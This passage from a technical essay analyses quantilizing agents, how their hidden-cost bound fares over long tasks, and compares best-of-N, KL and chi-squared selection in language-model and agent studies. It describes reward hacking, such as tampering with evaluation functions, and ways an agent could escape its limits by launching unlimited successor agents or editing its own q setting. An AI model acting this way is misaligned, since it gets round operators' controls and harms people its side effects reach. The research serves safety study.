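The experiments used a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and every empty tile had a reward of 0.1. The experiments compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, and with a soft-max version of Q-learning. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, with the quantilizing agent's results for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column, which follows from the agent's definition, is the reward from choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

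| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Soft-max | Quantilizing agent | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378, 0.133, 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594, 0.621, 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738, 0.666, 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied a lot because runs that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. With one goal tile, all three thresholds should give the same reward of about 0.45, because they all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so select the same two tiles. The measured rewards were lower and fell steeply as the threshold rose, so the agent in the experiment can't have behaved quite as its definition requires.

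The grid also breaks the assumption that high rewards are common, because most tiles offer only 0.1. If that assumption held, the theorem would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 with one corrupt tile among 25. With a single goal tile, half of the high-scoring options are corrupt, and even choosing between them with equal probability gives a true reward well below 0.64. Everitt and colleagues expect better results in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so an agent that accepted a score about a fifth lower could choose from a large range of winning strategies.

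## Whether the bound survives long tasks and new actions

The cost bound covers one draw from one fixed set of actions. On the server, that draw has so far been a complete plan, which the agent carries out without choosing again. An agent that decides step by step makes many draws, and each can make harmful behaviour more likely. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in some situations, including repeated games.

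### Two games

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two separate games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. Suppose q is 0.125. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. It could instead treat the pair as a single action and rank pairs by their total. The best eighth are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

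Suppose a pair does harm only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 0.125 × 0.125, or 1/64. Quantilizing the numbers separately produces a harmful pair every time, so the expected hidden cost is 64 times the base cost. Quantilizing the pair makes each harmful pair 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is 8 times the base cost, the most the bound allows.

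| Method | Expected total score | Largest possible multiple of the base cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizing the pair, q = 0.125 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilizing each game, q = 0.125 | 1.875 | 64 |
| Quantilizing the pair, q = 1/64 | 1.88 | 64 |

Quantilizing separately scores higher than quantilizing the pair at the same q because it selects much more strongly. A pair quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same worst case as separate quantilizing and scores slightly higher, as the optimality proof implies.

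The same reasoning applies to any number of steps. If the agent quantilizes each of n choices separately, each choice becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, given what has happened so far. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these probabilities, so

S(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(a₁, …, aₙ)/qⁿ,

where P is the sequence's probability under the base distribution and S is its probability under the agent. The bound on expected hidden cost is therefore C/qⁿ, with C now the base cost of a whole sequence. At q = 0.5, which discards only the worse half of the options each time, 20 steps give a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

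An operator who wants to keep the overall factor at 10 has to make each choice much less selective. Over 20 steps, q must be at least 0.89 at each step, so the agent can discard only the worst 11% of options. Over 1,000 steps, it can discard about 0.23%.

### Costs that add up

The factor returns to 1/q if the choices don't affect one another and the hidden cost of the sequence is the sum of the costs of the individual choices. The ordinary bound then applies to each choice, and adding up the bounds gives

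E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ C₁/q + … + Cₙ/q = C/q.

For example, if an agent frees space on 20 unrelated servers, each with a base cost of 0.0001, the total expected cost at q = 0.1 is at most 0.02, ten times what the administrators would cause on the same servers.

The choices must not affect one another because an early choice can make ordinary behaviour more harmful later. Deleting old files does little damage while the nightly backup is running. If the agent has switched the backup off to save space, the same deletions may destroy the only copy of something, and the old figure for their harm is wrong.

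Costs can also fail to add up in ordinary situations. Suppose two servers each hold a copy of the same measurements. On each server, 1% of the administrators' plans delete the copy, independently of the other server. Losing one copy does no harm, and both are lost in only 1 in 10,000 pairs of plans. An agent that quantilizes each server separately at q = 0.1 can delete each copy 10% of the time and so lose both 1% of the time, which is 100 times the base rate. An inspector who judged each server's plans separately would report a base cost of zero.

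Taylor describes an extreme case in which all the harm comes from the pattern of actions. Every minute, a trading agent either buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the agent chooses its trades so that the file contains the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But if the code is 100,000 bits long, random trading would produce it with a probability of 1 in 2^100,000, so the agent can be far more than twice as costly as random trading. Twice would be the limit if the costs of individual trades simply added up.

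The example shows that the additive assumption is too permissive, because an agent can satisfy it while doing enormous harm. Taylor doesn't claim that separate quantilizing would lead to this outcome. An agent that picks each trade for that trade's profit would write the program only by coincidence. Taylor leaves open whether some intermediate assumption could allow separate quantilizing and still rule out the agent that writes the program.

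How well the bound holds over a long task depends a lot on what the score at each step measures. If every score measures the chance of eventually reaching the same distant goal, each selection favors actions that lead toward it, and 20 mild selections can together produce something that people would do once in a million runs. If the score measures only how a person would judge the situation a few steps ahead, consequences after that don't raise an action's score.

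For example, a chess agent using this short-range scoring could search every few moves for a line of play that leads to a position the human player considers good but would need luck to reach. Over a whole game, it would play much better than the human but worse than an unrestricted engine. Its safety would then depend on how well the human judges positions, and people misjudge many of the moves that strong engines prefer.

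### Choosing a whole policy

The original bound applies again if the agent makes one choice for the entire task. For tasks with many steps, Carey has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation, and scores it by the total reward over an episode. Hidden cost can then depend on any pattern in the agent's behaviour, including the loss of two copies or the timing of a million trades. The probability of any such pattern rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

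Choosing a whole policy at once selects much more weakly than choosing step by step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, people choose correctly at each step half the time, and one wrong choice ruins the result. People then succeed about once in a million runs. A quantilizer that chooses a whole policy at q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000. To succeed reliably, it would have to sample about a million complete policies. An agent that looked at ten options at each step would examine only 200, and would find a correct choice at every step in about 98% of runs. Because strong selection takes so few samples when choosing step by step, an operator can easily select far more strongly than intended.

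Quantilizing over whole policies also makes the base distribution harder to check. By the rule of three, showing that the quantilizer's disaster rate is at most 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.1 requires about 30,000 runs from the base distribution without a disaster. If each run is a three-month project, that is 7,500 years of work for one team. An operator could check individual steps much faster, but would have to assume something about how their costs combine.

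An agent also has to learn the policies. Carey notes that his quantilizers had access only to recorded runs sampled from the base distribution, and that they only approximated the quantilizer the theorem describes. They learned by imitating the top-scoring runs, which can break the cap when success depends partly on luck.

Suppose that for 99% of requests, the administrators can free 50 GB by deleting old logs, and they do so. For the other 1%, the logs are too small, and the only plan that works is to delete a colleague's measurements. The administrators do that in 1 of every 1,000 such cases and otherwise report that they can't free the space. An agent then learns only from the successful runs. In every successful run where the logs were too small, the administrators deleted the measurements, so the agent learns to delete them whenever the logs are too small. It deletes measurements in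 1% of its runs, compared with 0.001% for the administrators.

When q is about 0.99, the bound allows an increase of about 1%, but the actual increase is 1,000-fold. The selected runs satisfied the cap, but while the agent can copy what the administrators did in those runs, it can't choose to have large logs. In this example, a quantilizer that drew a complete policy from the base distribution would satisfy the cap, because a policy of deleting the measurements whenever the logs are small would keep its low probability.

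### Limiting time in each state

A guarantee for a long task does not require treating every complete sequence as a separate action. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with many steps. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty that is never negative. Later rewards and penalties count for less. A trusted reference policy replaces the base distribution, and its average penalty is at most a known number η, which plays the role of C.

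For each state s, let R(s) be the share of its time that the reference policy spends there, with later steps weighted less, and let A(s) be the agent's share. The worst case puts all of the penalty on the state where A(s)/R(s) is largest. The agent's guaranteed performance is therefore

average reward − η × the largest value of A(s)/R(s).

A policy that maximizes this quantity is called quantilal. The formula has the same form as the one for a single choice, but the ratio now compares time spent in states rather than probabilities of whole histories. In the 20-step task, suppose a state records only the step number and the latest choice. An agent that always picks from the better half of the options spends at most twice as much time in any state as the reference policy does, even though its exact history may be a million times as likely as under that policy.

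Kosoy shows how to compute an exact quantilal policy by solving a linear programme. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, and the guaranteed value, which the programme maximises. The shares can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must be consistent with how the environment moves from state to state. They must also be zero in every state that the reference policy never visits. For each remaining state s, the guaranteed value can be at most the average reward minus ηA(s)/R(s). Dividing an action's share by the total for its state then gives the probability that the policy assigns to that action there.

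The time needed to quantilize grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as it does for ordinary optimization in the same model. Long tasks therefore don't in themselves make quantilizing intractable. But the agent has to know how the environment behaves and how much time the reference policy spends in each state. The result also assumes that the total cost is the sum over time of penalties that each depend on a single state.

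A designer can often meet this assumption by putting more information into the state. For the two copies of the measurements, the state only has to record which copies still exist. In the trading example, it would have to include the whole file so far, and a million trades can produce 2^1,000,000 different files. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would then take far too long. If the designer leaves the file out of the state, the algorithm runs quickly but the assumption is false. The designer therefore needs some idea of which past events could matter later, but doesn't need to know how much harm they would do.

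Adding information to the state can also weaken the guarantee. If the state in the 20-step task counts how many times the agent has picked the better half, the reference policy reaches a count of 20 about once in a million runs. An agent that always picks the better half reaches it every time, so the ratio is again about a million.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

Another way to protect a whole run is to let the agent act freely until the risk gets too high, then hand over to a trusted policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method of this kind for agents that learn while they work. The designer sets a budget for the total cost of an episode. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that will follow if it takes the action and the trusted policy then takes over. The agent takes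 the action if the sum is below the budget, and otherwise the trusted policy chooses the action.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5, because the total is 9, but not one with a future cost of 7. (The actual method counts later costs for less.)

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. Unlike the bound for separate quantilizing, this one doesn't multiply at each step. They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the trusted policy it started from and kept to the safety limit throughout training.

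This guarantee covers the whole run, but it doesn't replace the quantilizer's. Wendl and colleagues' agent has to observe the cost or learn to predict it, so somebody must have decided that hitting a tyre counts as a cost. If the cost function omitted a spectator's camera beside the track, the budget wouldn't protect it. The quantilizer's cost bound would cover the camera if actions drawn from the base distribution seldom destroyed it.

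The proof also requires a trusted policy that stays within the budget under every plausible model of the environment, and a learned model whose uncertainty bounds contain the true environment. The limit applies to expected cost over an episode. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both high-probability limits on entering particular states and agents that learn from one long run without resets.

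A quantilizer can use a similar fallback without observing any costs. Suppose it quantilizes at most k steps of a run and imitates the base distribution for the rest. Only those k steps contribute to the ratio, so the bound is C/qᵏ however long the run lasts. With q = 0.5 and k = 3, the expected cost is at most 8C. The agent would have to quantilize only the few decisions where doing so helps most.

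### New tools and relabelled plans

The figure for C can become wrong even if the agent's choices look the same as before. Suppose 2% of the administrators' plans run a command that clears temporary files. An upgrade extends the command to a folder where other teams keep their only copies, so each use now has a hidden cost of 1. Each plan's probability under the base distribution is unchanged, but C has risen from 0.0001 to about 0.02. At q = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.2. The administrators would probably stop using the command after the first accident, but an agent that draws on their old records would keep using it.

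A tool that nobody has used raises a different difficulty. Suppose a new program can free 50 GB by compressing files, without deleting anything. Its probability under the old base distribution is zero, so the quantilizer never uses it, and Carey's result that losses have no limit outside the base distribution explains why it shouldn't. The operator could add the program to the base distribution with a small weight w. If the program's expected hidden cost is t, the new base cost is

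(1 − w)C + wt,

and the quantilizer uses the program in at most w/q of its runs. With w = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, that is one run in 1,000. Even if every use had a cost of 1, the bound would rise only from 0.001 to about 0.002. This could work as a cautious trial.

But to let the agent use the program every time, the operator has to set w to at least q, which makes the bound at least t. The operator therefore can't use the theorem to show that a new action is safe, and needs separate evidence that t is small. The program is useful to the agent only in proportion to how much the operator trusts it.

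A quantilizer will also almost never take actions that have a tiny but positive base probability. If people would carry out some sequence of steps once in a billion runs, a quantilizer that chooses whole policies at q = 0.01 carries it out at most once in ten million runs. In practice, this rules out most disasters that depend on a precise sequence of steps, but also most inventions.

How the designer lists the options also matters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer whose base distribution gives equal probability to every option on a list. Options that tie at the cut-off receive probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose the list contains 100 plans for the server, all of which free the space and have the same score, and one of which is dangerous. The agent picks the dangerous plan 1% of the time at any q. If the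 list instead includes 900 versions of that plan, differing only in the name of a temporary file, it has 999 entries and the agent picks a dangerous one about 90% of the time.

The cost bound still holds, because C has risen from 0.01 to 0.90 along with the agent's expected cost. But the plans themselves have not changed. An agent that wrote its own list of candidates could cause this by accident if it generated many variations on a plan that scored well.

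A base distribution that reflects how often people take each action doesn't have this problem. If the administrators choose the dangerous plan 1% of the time, its 900 versions share that 1%, and at q = 0.1 their total probability can't exceed 10%. This is a good reason to sample from people's behaviour, or from a model of it, instead of giving equal weight to everything the agent could do.

New situations cause problems even when the actions are familiar. Kosoy's linear programme keeps the agent out of states that the reference policy never visits. The algorithm leaves the choice of action arbitrary in any state the agent doesn't expect to reach, which is harmless if the model of the environment is right. But if a disk fails in a way the model ruled out, the agent may end up in such a state anyway, with no guidance on what to do. A designer would have to add a rule for those cases, such as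 stopping or asking a person.

### Building other agents

An agent can also escape limits on its own choices by handing the task to another agent. MIRI's argument that a quantilizer will seldom build a maximizer holds only if such delegation is rare under the base distribution. If 1 in 100,000 of the administrators' plans launches an agent that pursues the task without limit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 launches one in at most 1 run in 10,000. But administrators also write scripts, schedule jobs and hand work to software agents. If 10% of their plans hand over the whole task, and those plans score best, the quantilizer can hand it over every time.

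In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization will "tile", meaning that a quantilizer would keep its design when improving itself or building successors. On the server, the utility function rewards only freeing disk space, and a successor that searches harder may free the space more reliably.

The two arguments are compatible. MIRI argues that the cap limits how often a quantilizer builds a kind of successor that people rarely build, while Demski and Garrabrant warn that a successor may not quantilize. Which argument matters more depends on how the designer describes actions. If an action includes the complete code of any program the agent launches, the cap applies to that code. A maximizer that people would almost never write stays very unlikely, and C already includes whatever harm people's own programs do. If the action is only "write a script to handle this", the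 cap limits how often the agent writes a script but not what the script contains. The agent could then fill in the details with an unlimited search, and the figure for people's scripts would be a poor guide to the result.

Changes to the agent's own settings raise the same issue. Suppose a configuration file on the server stores the value of q, and administrators often edit configuration files. If the action is defined only as "edit the configuration", the agent could set q close to zero and then make every later choice almost as a maximizer would. If the action specifies the exact edit, the agent is unlikely to make that change unless people would make it themselves.

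Rarity also gives less protection over many requests. At the maximum rate of 1 run in 10,000, a quantilizer that handles 10,000 separate requests has a 63% chance of launching at least one unlimited agent. The administrators handling the same number of requests would have about a 10% chance. One such agent may be enough to cause serious harm, since it can keep working after the quantilizer has finished.

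An operator can reduce this risk by removing from the base distribution every plan that launches an agent or changes the quantilizer's settings. The quantilizer then loses some useful automation, and the filter must detect a new agent even inside an ordinary-looking script. The operator could also allow delegation only to programs that people have already tested, which would make the successor's design a separate requirement rather than something quantilizing has to preserve.

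## What tests on games and language models show

Few researchers have built and tested quantilizers. Carey did so in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward visible to the agent and a hidden true score. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, and it loses a point of true score at every time step. The visible reward is how far to the right the car is, so a maximizer stays on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the visible reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the visible reward is the game's own score, and the hidden penalty is the share of time the ball spends between two bumpers, where an agent can trap it and score indefinitely by nudging the table.

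Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction q of human demonstrations, ranked by visible reward. He compared these agents with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the visible reward. The paper describes values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

| Task | Demonstrations | Left at q = 0.01 | Quantilizers compared with the maximizer | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
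|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | Better | Somewhat worse |

(The paper's separate counts for the two people who recorded the Hopper demonstrations add up to 3,735.)

The maximizers all earned a high visible reward and a low true score. The Hopper maximizer, for example, leaned forward until it fell over. But people who leaned further forward in their demonstrations also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of demonstrations by lean were good to imitate. Lean is therefore a useful score among ordinary actions that fails at the extreme, which is the situation where quantilizing should help.

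Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has a hidden effect that can never be a benefit, so the cost bound applies only there. The quantilizers still did worse than imitation on it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but not an improvement over imitation.

Carey names two sources of error, a limited sample of demonstrations and training that only approximates the quantilizer. Both probably mattered a lot in pinball, where the strictest quantilizer had about four games to learn from. The visible reward also showed no clear trend as q fell, although stricter selection should have raised it. The pinball result may therefore be due more to learning from a few games than to quantilizing.

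### Choosing among actual draws

An agent that picks one of its actual draws avoids the training error, and it still has a cost bound. Suppose it draws N outputs from the base distribution, keeps the k with the best scores, and picks one of those with equal probability. On average, N × p(a) of the draws are the action a, and the agent picks any given draw with probability at most 1/k. The probability S(a) that it takes action a therefore satisfies

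S(a) ≤ (N/k) × p(a).

Multiplying the bound on each action's probability by the action's hidden cost and summing over all actions, as in the original proof, shows that the expected hidden cost is at most (N/k)C. For an agent that draws a thousand plans and keeps the best hundred, the bound of 10C holds exactly, even though the agent only approximates a 0.1-quantilizer.

Best-of-N sampling is the case where k = 1, so its bound is NC, as in the earlier example with 100 draws. N therefore corresponds to 1/q, so tests of best-of-N sampling, which is far more common in practice, are also indirect evidence about quantilizers.

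The two methods still spread their choices differently. An output's position u in the base distribution's ranking runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that best-of-N makes outputs at position u about Nu^(N−1) times as likely as they are in the base distribution. For N = 10, this ratio is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it. Its average choice is at the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to match that average, which raises its bound to 19C.

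### Why a KL penalty protects less

Developers who train language models on an imperfect reward commonly add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare event becomes much more common. Suppose a model raises the probability of some disaster from one in a million to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the original is

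0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats,

although the disaster is now 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a q of about 0.92, so it can make the disaster at most 1.09 times as likely. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment also kept within a KL limit.

Whether an agent has a reason to concentrate on rare outputs depends on how badly the reward can overrate them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are light-tailed, so that larger errors quickly become rarer, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while achieving no more true utility than the original model.

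For example, suppose the reward overrates a share 1/x² of outputs by more than x. An agent could choose among outputs overrated by more than 100,000 once in every 1,000 runs and behave like the original model the rest of the time. This would add at least 100 to its expected reward and require a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.015 nats. If the share were e^(−x) instead, the same strategy would require about 100 nats. In the first, heavy-tailed case, a quantilizer limited to 0.015 nats would raise the average overrating only from 2 to about 2.02.

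Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They therefore derived the possibility of this kind of catastrophic failure but did not observe it in current reward models. They expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, because such distributions are common in practice.

Later work has often replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which limits the average probability ratio, while KL divergence limits the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the example of the 1% disaster, the average ratio over the agent's own choices is about 101, so the change produces a large chi-squared divergence. In the table, each kind of limit is set at the level that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 just meets. The last column gives the highest probability that any agent within the limit could assign to a one-in-a-million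 event.

| What the limit restricts | Level | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio (KL divergence) | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Average ratio (chi-squared divergence) | 10 | 0.3% |
| Every ratio (the quantilizer's cap) | 10 | 0.001% |

These are worst cases, and a KL-penalized agent can behave much better when no output has an enormous score. Khalaf and colleagues replace raw scores with percentiles, which lie between 0 and 1. They also introduce a variant of best-of-N that draws a random number of outputs, and show that it closely matches the best KL-penalized agent for percentile scores. This variant multiplies the probability of any output by at most its average number of draws. Ranking outputs by percentile, as a quantilizer always does, therefore removes much of the danger that heavy-tailed scores create.

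### When more draws make answers worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how far selection can improve a language model's answers when the reward is imperfect. The results depend on coverage, or how well the model's ordinary answers already include good ones. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a policy that draws only from its correct answers makes each of them 20 times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is 20. A higher coefficient means worse coverage.

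They prove that no method can guarantee a loss in true reward below

¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error of the reward),

where the model's ordinary answers determine the mean squared error. With a coefficient of 20 and a typical error of 0.05, this is about 0.056. No amount of computation gets around the limit, because it comes from the errors in the reward.

For best-of-N, their bound on the loss has two parts: the risk of never drawing a good answer, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, and the risk of picking an overrated answer, which grows in proportion to √N times the typical error. Ignoring constants, a typical error of 0.05 makes the second part 0.1 at N = 4, 0.5 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 400, which is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also construct problems where the loss does grow this way, so an operator can't assume that more draws are safe.

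The cost bound grows in proportion to N rather than √N because its only assumption is a limit on the average error, which allows rare errors to be much larger. It is still sometimes tighter than the square-root formula. If 1 output in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the cost bound at N = 100 is 0.01, while the square-root formula gives 0.1. If every output has an error of 0.01, the cost bound is 1 and the square-root formula still gives 0.1.

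Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to avoid the decline at large N. Their method gives no probability to answers that score below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far they score above it. This resembles a quantilizer with a gradual slope instead of a sharp cutoff. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.05, no answer becomes more than 21 times as likely. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the ratio could approach e²⁰, or about 485 million. Drawing more answers doesn't loosen the chi-squared limit, whereas in best-of-N it also makes the agent select more strongly.

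They tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and resampled from these to simulate different numbers of draws. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 draws. Each cell lists best-of-N first and the chi-squared method second.

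| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Best-of-N improved accuracy in ten of the twelve cases even at 8,192 draws, where the cost bound guarantees nothing. Both declines occurred with the smallest reward model, and the decline on MMLU was about as large as its margin of error. An informative score can therefore keep the actual result far from the worst case.

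The chi-squared method was never more than one point behind best-of-N, so capping the ratio reduced performance little here. This is slight evidence against Shah and colleagues' doubts about performance. But many of the differences aren't statistically significant, and the comparison chose the best penalty weight for the chi-squared method but did not choose the best N for best-of-N. The base model could also already answer these questions some of the time.

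### Finding the best number of draws

An operator might hope to raise N until the average true reward starts to fall, then stop. Khalaf and colleagues support this approach with a theorem that, as N increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction only once.

As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half by score and for those between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and zero for all others. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.5^N + 0.999^N − 0.99^N. It falls from 0.51 at N = 1 to 0.07 at N = 6, rises to 0.70 at N = 250, and falls below 0.01 at N = 5,000. The claim holds for best-of-N if the true reward itself has at most one turning point as the score rises. An operator who can't confirm this condition may stop too early,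 or may take a rise after an early decline as a sign that the danger has passed.

Their experiments did show the expected rise and fall. One used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only at the top, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When this affected the top 5% of responses, best-of-N's true reward began to fall at about 50 draws. A softer version, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, then achieved about 10% more true reward.

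A more realistic test used small reward models trained to imitate the preferences of a larger one, whose scores stood in for the true reward. The small models scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, tuning the strength of selection found the peak. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was to imitate the base model, as in task B, where only harmful plans scored well.

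The tuning method needs true scores for a sample of responses. If the scores measure helpfulness, a developer can get them from a slower, better judge. The quantilizer's operator has no such judge for harms that nobody thought to list, so this method can't replace the cost bound for side effects.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt, using only the visible scores. Hsu and colleagues call a prompt heavy-tailed if many responses score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for large errors. In the *Best-of-Tails* model, a parameter κ sets the share of responses near the maximum. With κ = 0.5, 1 response in 10,000 scores within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 5, about 40% do.

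Strong selection is worth the risk when high scores are rare, because finding one brings a large gain. If many responses already score near the top, picking the highest adds little, so the agent should stay closer to the base model.

Hsu and colleagues estimate κ from the highest-scoring responses and use it to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They tested this with 1 to 1,024 draws on the same three question sets and on a set of human-preference prompts. Best-of-N at first improved the true results, then often made them worse while the visible score kept rising. The chi-squared method resisted this decline but stopped improving early. Their adaptive method reached higher peaks than the chi-squared method and avoided the later decline. They warn that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 responses.

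### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Developers often sample N answers, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and pick the best-scoring answer that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when some unsafe answers pass the filter. Even if few do, they can make up most of the answers picked. If 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe one, best-of-N picks an unsafe answer 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

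In the main experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 prompts intended to elicit harmful content. One model filtered the answers, another ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe. With a single draw, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 draws, the figure rose to 13.4%. With the same answers and filter but a different ranking model, it fell to 6.8%.

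If each unsafe answer has a cost of 1, the cost bound for the filtered answers reaches 1 at N = 11 and guarantees nothing for larger N. The measured rate of unsafe answers rose by a factor of only about 1.5 with one ranking model and fell with the other. The bound held, but the developer couldn't use it to tell which ranking model was safer.

Wachi and colleagues prove that a chi-squared limit keeps the share of unsafe choices below a fixed level no matter how many answers the agent draws. But the limit doesn't distinguish unsafe answers from safe ones once they have passed the filter. With the second ranking model, their chi-squared method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-N, because it stayed closer to a base distribution in which 9.1% of answers were unsafe. A quantilizer would have the same problem, since limiting the probability ratio doesn't lower C.

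### From answers to actions

These language-model studies mostly measure the quality of single answers, by whether an answer matches a known solution, whether a stronger reward model scores it highly, or whether a classifier labels it safe. None of these measures would detect a side effect such as the deletion of a colleague's file. A wrong answer to a mathematics question is a failure at the task itself, whereas a model can succeed completely at its task and still cause a side effect.

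Accuracy is a poor guide to rare harm. Selection could improve average accuracy by ten points while raising the rate of some serious harm from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 100. To detect that increase, an experiment has to measure the harm specifically and include enough runs to observe it.

Some tests of agents come closer to the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the AI safety gridworlds, small simulated environments with a visible reward and a separate, hidden measure of safety. Directly optimizing the visible reward reliably raised it but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes made it worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on tasks that require a series of tool operations, where the models can take shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate their work. Both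 study how agents exploit a flawed reward, but neither tests whether quantilizing reduces the harm.

Nobody appears to have published a test of quantilization itself on language-model agents in 2025 or 2026. The best-of-N results don't substitute for one, because Wachi and colleagues limit their theory to candidates that the agent draws independently. Their theory can cover complete runs drawn from a fixed policy, but not an agent that revises its plan in response to earlier scores.

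A direct test could use the resampling method from the language-model studies. Researchers would record complete runs of an agent in an isolated environment, score each run on its task, and separately inspect every run for side effects. They could then calculate a quantilizer's expected hidden cost at many values of q from the same recordings.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded runs destroy someone's data, at a cost of 1 each, so that C is 0.02. If 6 of these are among the 100 best-scoring runs, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of 6/100, or 0.06, compared with a bound of 0.2. At q = 0.01, the estimate would use only ten runs, so testing stronger selection would require many more recorded runs.

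## Whether the bound answers the worry about indifferent choice

The scores in the language-model tests usually rank one answer above another, but a bounded goal often gives every plan that meets it the same score. On the server, 4,000 of 10,000 equally likely plans free the 50 GB, and the utility function gives the one that destroys a colleague's measurements the same score as the other 3,999. How often a quantilizer picks the destructive plan therefore depends on how it chooses among plans that tie.

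### Sharing the choice in proportion

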